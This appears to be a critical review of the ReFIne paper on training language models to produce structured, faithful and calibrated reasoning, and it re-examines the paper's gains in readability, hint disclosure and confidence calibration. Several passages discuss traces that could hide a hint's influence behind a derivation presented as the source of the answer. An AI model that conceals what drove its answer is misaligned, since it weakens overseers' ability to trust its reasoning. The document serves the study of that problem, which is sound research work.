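ReFIne is a training method meant to improve readability, faithfulness and calibration together. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports gains over a comparison model of 44.0% in "interpretability", 18.8% in faithfulness and 42.4% in reliability. A later version of the paper adds other judges, baselines, exams, subjects and a second model family, so readers can see which gains remain when one part of the test changes at a time.

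### What ReFIne trains

A ReFIne model writes its output in six labelled blocks:

1. *Understanding* restates the problem.
2. *Facts* lists every given value and condition.
3. *Plan* sets out the steps.
4. The *derivation* works through the problem and cites the first three blocks.
5. *Final answer* gives the result with a short justification.
6. *Self-assessment* reviews the solution and ends with a confidence from 0 to 10.

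The project page for *ReFIne* shows an output for a school problem about selling duck eggs. The facts block lists 16 eggs laid, 3 eaten, 4 used for baking and a price of $2 per egg. The derivation follows the plan step by step and finds 9 eggs left and an income of $18. The self-assessment ends with a score of 10 out of 10.

The training has two stages. For fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B wrote the blocks for 10,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded the outputs with wrong answers. About 8,000 remained, mostly with high confidence. To get more variety, the researchers lowered some of the scores without changing their order, so that every value from 0 to 10 appeared. At this stage, the model is therefore trained on low confidence scores only alongside correct answers.

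The second stage is GRPO on 2,000 problems, of which Qwen3-8B had failed 1,400. The reward is the average of four parts:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{corr}} + r_{\text{struct}} + r_{\text{ref}} + r_{\text{conf}}\right)$$

- $r_{\text{corr}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- $r_{\text{struct}}$ is 1 if every block's tags appear exactly once and in order.
- $r_{\text{ref}}$ gives a third of a point for each of the first three blocks that the derivation names. The first version by Sun and colleagues looks for the literal tags, while the expanded version prints only the words, such as "plan".
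- $r_{\text{conf}}$ is $1 - (q - z)^2$, where $q$ is the confidence divided by 10 and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A missing confidence costs a full point.

Apart from a constant, the correctness and confidence parts add up to the reward with a Brier term that Damani and colleagues used.

The reward includes no check for validity or for a hint. If the model sorted the pens trace, with its two slips, into the right blocks and stated a confidence of 10, it would get the full reward of 1. A wrong answer in perfect format with a confidence of 0 gets 0.75, the same as a right answer with a confidence of 10 and a derivation that cites no earlier block.

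The comparison model, called Plain, starts from the same Qwen3 model and has the same data budget. It learns from ordinary traces, and GRPO rewards it only for correct answers. This makes it a well-matched baseline for measuring the combined effect of the blocks and the extra rewards. Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of model with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them ten times each on the 2024 AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, the science set.

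### What the three percentages mean

The faithfulness figure is a difference in percentage points. The twelve published disclosure rates for each kind of model average 70.1% for Plain and 88.9% for ReFIne, a gap of 18.8 points.

The interpretability figure seems to measure how much more often the judge preferred ReFIne to Plain, not how much easier the traces became to read. In one table, the judge preferred ReFIne in 72.0% of pairs and Plain in 28.0% for the smallest models, a lead of 44.1 points.

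The 42.4% reliability figure is harder to reconstruct. Based on the published tables, the share of answers with a stated confidence rises by an average of 58 points, average ECE falls by 54%, and average AUROC rises by 19%. None of these matches 42.4%, so the figure probably combines several measures, which are more useful separately.

### Three kinds of judge

In the main readability test, QwQ-32B compared two traces for the same problem and picked the one that was easier to follow. QwQ comes from the same Qwen family as the models it judged, so Sun and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

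| Judge | Models | ReFIne easier | Equal | Plain easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, harder exams | 8B | 68.3% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus | 1.7B | 32.1% | 39.5% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4B | 32.7% | 43.7% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus | 8B | 26.3% | 52.0% | 21.7% |
| People | 8B | 52.4% | 0.9% | 46.7% |

QwQ almost never called a pair equal, but that doesn't explain why it chose ReFIne so often. With ties excluded, QwQ chose ReFIne in 68% of the 8B pairs, compared with 55% for Claude Opus and 53% for people. The comparison is inexact because the exams differ, but most of the readability gain seems to depend on QwQ being the judge.

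The human result is compatible with no preference between ReFIne and Plain. Three workers judged each of 20 problems per benchmark, which should give 240 judgements, but the published percentages fit 227, with 119 for ReFIne, 106 for Plain and 2 ties. If people chose at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time under an exact test. Using the full 240 hardly changes this. The test also treats the judgements as independent, although each problem received three, so it probably overstates how informative the study is.

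People preferred Plain to ReFIne on MATH-500, by 33 judgements to 25, and preferred ReFIne on the other three sets. None of these four differences is significant either.

ReFIne has better support when the strength of the preferences is considered. Sixty judgements called the ReFIne trace *clearly* easier and 23 said the same of Plain, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance. Among judgements that called one trace *slightly* easier, 83 favoured Plain and 59 favoured ReFIne. Some readers evidently found the blocks very helpful, while somewhat more mildly preferred ordinary traces. If a clear preference counts as two points and a slight one as one, which is an arbitrary weighting, ReFIne leads by 2.3 standard errors before any correction for the shared problems.

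QwQ's figures for ReFIne-1.7B are 64.55%, 7.48%, 10.56% and 17.41% both in the table comparing it with Plain and in the table comparing it with the original Qwen3-1.7B. Two different comparisons are unlikely to match to the second decimal in all four categories, so at least one row is probably a copying mistake. Three further training runs of ReFIne-1.7B won between 70% and 77% of comparisons with Plain, so the figures are plausible for that comparison.

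The table with the Plain comparison has two rows for models trained without one part of the reward, and their percentages add up to 106.0 and 93.0. Swapping the last entries of the two rows makes both totals 99.5, which suggests that someone transposed them. The paper concludes that removing the reward for references damages readability most. But with or without the swap, the table suggests that removing the confidence reward does more damage. QwQ preferred the ReFIne model trained without the confidence reward in 59.5% of pairs, compared with 69.7% for the one trained without the reference reward.

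### The original model as a baseline

The original Qwen3 models had much more training than either Plain or ReFIne, with data and methods that Alibaba has not published. Sun and colleagues therefore call them an unfair baseline for judging ReFIne's training. They are right, because any further training on a few thousand examples can change a model in ways unrelated to the blocks. But someone deciding whether to replace Qwen3 with ReFIne needs this comparison.

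These are the average disclosure rates over the four benchmarks, worked out from the published figures:

| Size | Plain | Original Qwen3 | ReFIne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 65% | 81% | 79% |
| 4B | 66% | 75% | 94% |
| 8B | 79% | 73% | 93% |

At 1.7B, the original model disclosed hints more than ReFIne did on every benchmark except the AIME, which was one of four. ReFIne's apparent gain at this size comes from a drop in Plain, whose training seems to have made the model less open about hints. At 4B and 8B, ReFIne disclosed more than both Plain and the original model on every benchmark. Averaged over all three sizes, ReFIne's gain is 18.8 points over Plain and 12.6 points over the original models.

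Accuracy also fell. On the 2024 AIME, the smallest model dropped from 46.7% in its original version to 29.3% with ReFIne, the middle one from 73.0% to 57.0%, and the largest from 74.3% to 67.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest model dropped from 38.6% to 25.5%, about what guessing would give. Plain scored close to ReFIne on most of these benchmarks, so the further training itself probably caused much of the loss.

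The training seed also matters. The three repeat runs of ReFIne-1.7B disclosed 77.9%, 88.0% and 71.8% of hints on MATH-500. Plain's single reported run disclosed 71.4%, so the third repeat showed practically no gain. On GSM8K, the repeats' accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 83.0%, although resampling any one of them changed its score by less than a point. The ReFIne-1.7B model in the main results is more accurate than all three repeats on AIME, MATH-500 and GSM8K. The larger models have much bigger disclosure gains but no such repeats.

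### Harder exams

The disclosure gains hold up very well on harder problems. This table shows how ReFIne differs from Plain, in percentage points:

| Size | Disclosure, AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | +7 | +27 | +27 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −2.7 |
| 4B | +61 | +43 | +43 | −9.3 | −4.0 | −6.3 |
| 8B | +50 | +35 | +30 | −11.7 | −5.7 | −3.7 |

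The average disclosure gain is 36 points, nearly twice the gain on the four main benchmarks. But ReFIne is less accurate in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.6 points. The largest loss is on the 2025 AIME, where ReFIne-8B scored 56.7% and Plain-8B 68.3%. If both averages come from ten runs, the standard error from sampling is about 2.5 points, so sampling noise can't explain the 11.6-point gap on these 30 problems.

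In their main results, Sun and colleagues describe the two models' accuracy as broadly comparable, which is reasonable for MATH-500 and GSM8K but not for the hardest exams. They acknowledge the loss on those exams and attribute it to the training effort that goes into the other goals. The reward fits that explanation, since correctness is all of Plain's reward but directly makes up a quarter of the other model's.

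### Other subjects and another model family

Outside mathematics, Sun and colleagues used CommonsenseQA (everyday questions), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CodeMMLU (code understanding). ReFIne disclosed more hints than Plain in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the ninth. QwQ again chose ReFIne's traces over Plain's.

Calibration did not transfer as well. These are the ECE values for the two larger model sizes, with Plain's coverage in brackets. ReFIne's coverage was at least 99.9%.

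| Model | CommonsenseQA | CodeMMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFIne-4B | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Plain-4B | 0.043 (91%) | 0.033 (88%) | 0.038 (92%) |
| ReFIne-8B | 0.139 | 0.068 | 0.082 |
| Plain-8B | 0.068 (94%) | 0.053 (44%) | 0.060 (95%) |

Plain was better calibrated in all six comparisons. Missing confidences might explain the result for Plain-8B on CodeMMLU, but on the other tests Plain gave a confidence for about nine answers in ten. ReFIne's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on code and science, while Plain's was better on CommonsenseQA. At 1.7B, ReFIne had the lower ECE on all three sets, but Plain stated a confidence for at most 22% of its answers there.

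The researchers applied the same training to a model from a different family, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Disclosure rose by 36 points on the 2024 AIME, 25 on GSM8K and 11 on MATH-500, but only 1 on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.5 points. Calibration was again mixed. ReFIne had the lower ECE on GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K, and Plain on the AIME (0.100 against 0.169) and MATH-500 (0.059 against 0.090). Plain's AIME figure covers only 27% of its answers, all with the same stated confidence.

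So the disclosure gain is the one that transfers best. Its size still depends on what the disclosure test counts.

### Does listing a hint disclose its influence?

The disclosure figures come from a hint test in which a professor gives the right answer, and any explicit mention of the hint counts as disclosure. As in other tests with correct hints, the model reaches some of its changed answers by solving the problem again.

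Re-solving affects both models, but it can also create a gap between their measured rates. Adding the hint raises ReFIne's accuracy 1.35 times as much as Plain's, so a larger share of ReFIne's changed answers probably comes from the hint. Suppose each model re-solves 75 problems without using or mentioning the hint. Plain uses the hint on another 100 and ReFIne on another 135, and each mentions it in 80% of the cases where it uses it. The measured rates would then be 80/175 (46%) for Plain and 108/210 (51%) for ReFIne. ReFIne would score almost 6 points higher even though both models mention the hints they use at the same rate. This effect could explain a small gain, but not one of 30 or 40 points.

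The facts block is a more serious reason to doubt the gain. It is meant to list everything given in the prompt, which includes the professor's line. Sun and colleagues themselves attribute the gain partly to this block. They also found that ReFIne was 1.28 times as likely as Plain to mention the hint across all problems, including those where the hint changed nothing.

In the pens example, a ReFIne model might write in its facts block that the teacher says 8 pounds, then give the four-groups derivation without mentioning the teacher again. The test would count this as a disclosure, even though the trace would present the derivation as the source of the answer. A judge that looked for dependence, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Young's comparison of graders, would probably reject it.

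ReFIne's larger benefit from hints may also have a drawback, since a model that makes more use of a professor's correct answer might also make more use of a wrong one. Testing this would require wrong hints, and all the reported hints were correct.

The reward experiments don't show where the gain comes from. For the 1.7B model, removing the reward for references changed disclosure by −6.8 to +4.4 points, and removing the confidence reward changed it by −3.2 to +2.3. Repeating the full training produced differences of up to 16 points on MATH-500, so these changes could easily be due to the training seed. A better experiment would keep all the rewards and leave out the facts block.

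### Confidence on paper and in use

At least 99.4% of ReFIne's answers to the four main benchmarks include a confidence estimate. Only 5% to 6% of Plain's answers to the 2024 AIME do, or fewer than two of the 30 problems per run. Sun and colleagues mark the resulting ECE and AUROC as unreliable, and they don't calculate these scores for Plain on the harder exams.

This difference in coverage is useful to know but easy to overrate, because ReFIne's training includes a block for the confidence and a penalty for leaving it out, while Plain is only prompted for one at test time. The original Qwen3 models state a confidence for between 26% and 57% of AIME problems, so Plain's training seems to have weakened this ability. Asking again whenever the confidence was missing would have made the comparison much fairer.

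Plain-8B's ECE of 0.708 on GSM8K is also strange, because its accuracy there is close to ReFIne-8B's 94.7%. Overconfidence can't produce such a large error when only about one answer in twenty is wrong. These figures imply an average stated confidence of roughly 0.24 to 0.35, so Plain-8B would have to be very underconfident.

The prompt may have caused Plain's low confidence scores on GSM8K. When Qwen3-8B wrote the training examples for ReFIne, its prompt told it to start from a confidence of 0 or 1 and to report 5 to 7 if its confidence was higher. Plain may have received similar instructions, but the paper doesn't print the prompt it used for Plain. Such instructions should have lowered confidence on other benchmarks too, yet Plain-8B's ECE is only 0.105 on MATH-500. An error in parsing some of the GSM8K confidences would explain the pattern better. In either case, the large improvement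 on GSM8K is weak evidence that ReFIne is better at recognizing its own mistakes.

The most surprising result comes from training the 1.7B model without the confidence reward:

| ECE of ReFIne-1.7B | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.305 | 0.279 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Full reward, three repeats | 0.203–0.410 | 0.234–0.399 | 0.082–0.120 | 0.141–0.205 |
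| No confidence reward | 0.116 | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.070 |

Calibration improved on three of the four benchmarks when the model was trained without the calibration reward. On those three, ECE was lower than in any of the four runs with the full reward. AUROC was also higher on three benchmarks. The paper reports worse calibration, but this is true only for MATH-500. Coverage stayed above 99%, so the fine-tuning must have taught the model to state a confidence.

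There is only one run without the confidence reward, so the training seed might explain part of the difference. The way GRPO scales rewards within a group might also contribute. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are right and in perfect format, one with a confidence of 10 and three with 9. Their rewards differ by only 0.0025, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. Training therefore pushes confidence strongly towards 10 when all four attempts succeed, and towards 0 when all four fail. When only some succeed, the correctness reward dominates and confidence has little effect. This could drive confidence to extremes even though the reward favours honesty, but nobody has tested this on ReFIne.

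To test whether the confidence depends on the trace, Sun and colleagues replaced words and numbers in finished traces with random ones, kept the final answer, and had the model state its confidence again. Average confidence fell on every benchmark at every model size, but often only slightly. For ReFIne-8B, it fell from 9.75 to 9.48 on MATH-500 and from 9.80 to 9.67 on GSM8K. The trace has some influence, but a model that stays almost fully confident in a damaged solution isn't checking it carefully. Even with intact traces, ReFIne-8B's wrong answers on GSM8K had an average confidence of 8.6, compared with 9.9 for right ones.

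### Does the derivation depend on the blocks?

The paper's second measure of faithfulness, commitment faithfulness, is whether the derivation agrees with the understanding, facts and plan that precede it. As judges, QwQ-32B found agreement in 89% to 100% of traces, depending on the benchmark and which of the three was checked, and Claude Opus found it in at least 96%. Human ratings were somewhat lower, at 83% to 94%. The measure tests self-consistency, so a trace could pass even if a hidden hint had determined the answer.

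The reward for references made little difference to how often derivations follow the understanding block. For the 1.7B model on the AIME, GRPO raised the share of derivations that cite the block from 7% to 94%, but the share that follow it was 98% both before and after. Claude Opus judged that between 92% and 98% of the new citations used the content they cited, but the models had already been following the blocks without citing them.

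A corruption test gives stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues took outputs with right answers, multiplied every number in the first three blocks by a random factor between 2 and 5, and had the model write the rest again. In the pens example, the facts block might now contain an order for 36 pens, while the original question would still contain 12. Because they selected only outputs with right answers, accuracy starts at 100% and any wrong answer lowers it.

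The researchers did not rerun the same outputs with the blocks intact, so some of the drop may come from the model failing a problem it had solved once by luck. The published accuracies limit how large that part can be. Outputs with right answers come mostly from problems that are easier for the model, so an unchanged rerun should succeed at least as often as the model usually does. A model with 84% accuracy would therefore lose at most 16 points by chance. The table shows the measured drop in points, with this limit in brackets.

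| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFIne-1.7B | 37.5 (71) | 50.0 (75) | 26.7 (16) | 37.3 (16) |
| ReFIne-4B | 36.8 (43) | 21.3 (59) | 9.0 (8) | 22.0 (9) |
| ReFIne-8B | 18.8 (33) | 13.5 (46) | 4.4 (5) | 9.5 (5) |

The drop exceeds the limit in five of the twelve cases, all on GSM8K or MATH-500, so the corrupted numbers must have caused some of the errors in those cases. In the other seven, chance alone could in principle explain the whole drop, although the real effect of chance is probably well below the limit. The paper's largest drop, 50 points on GPQA-Diamond, is among these seven because the 1.7B model's accuracy there is no better than guessing.

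The larger models lost less accuracy, but that doesn't show they used the blocks less. When Sun and colleagues read some of the traces, they found these models often adopted the corrupted numbers at first, then reread the question, noticed the conflict and corrected themselves. Counting how often the corrupted numbers appear in the derivation would measure this influence better than counting wrong answers. The researchers' claim covers only the link between the blocks and the derivation, and they say that whether the trace reflects the model's internal computation remains an open problem.
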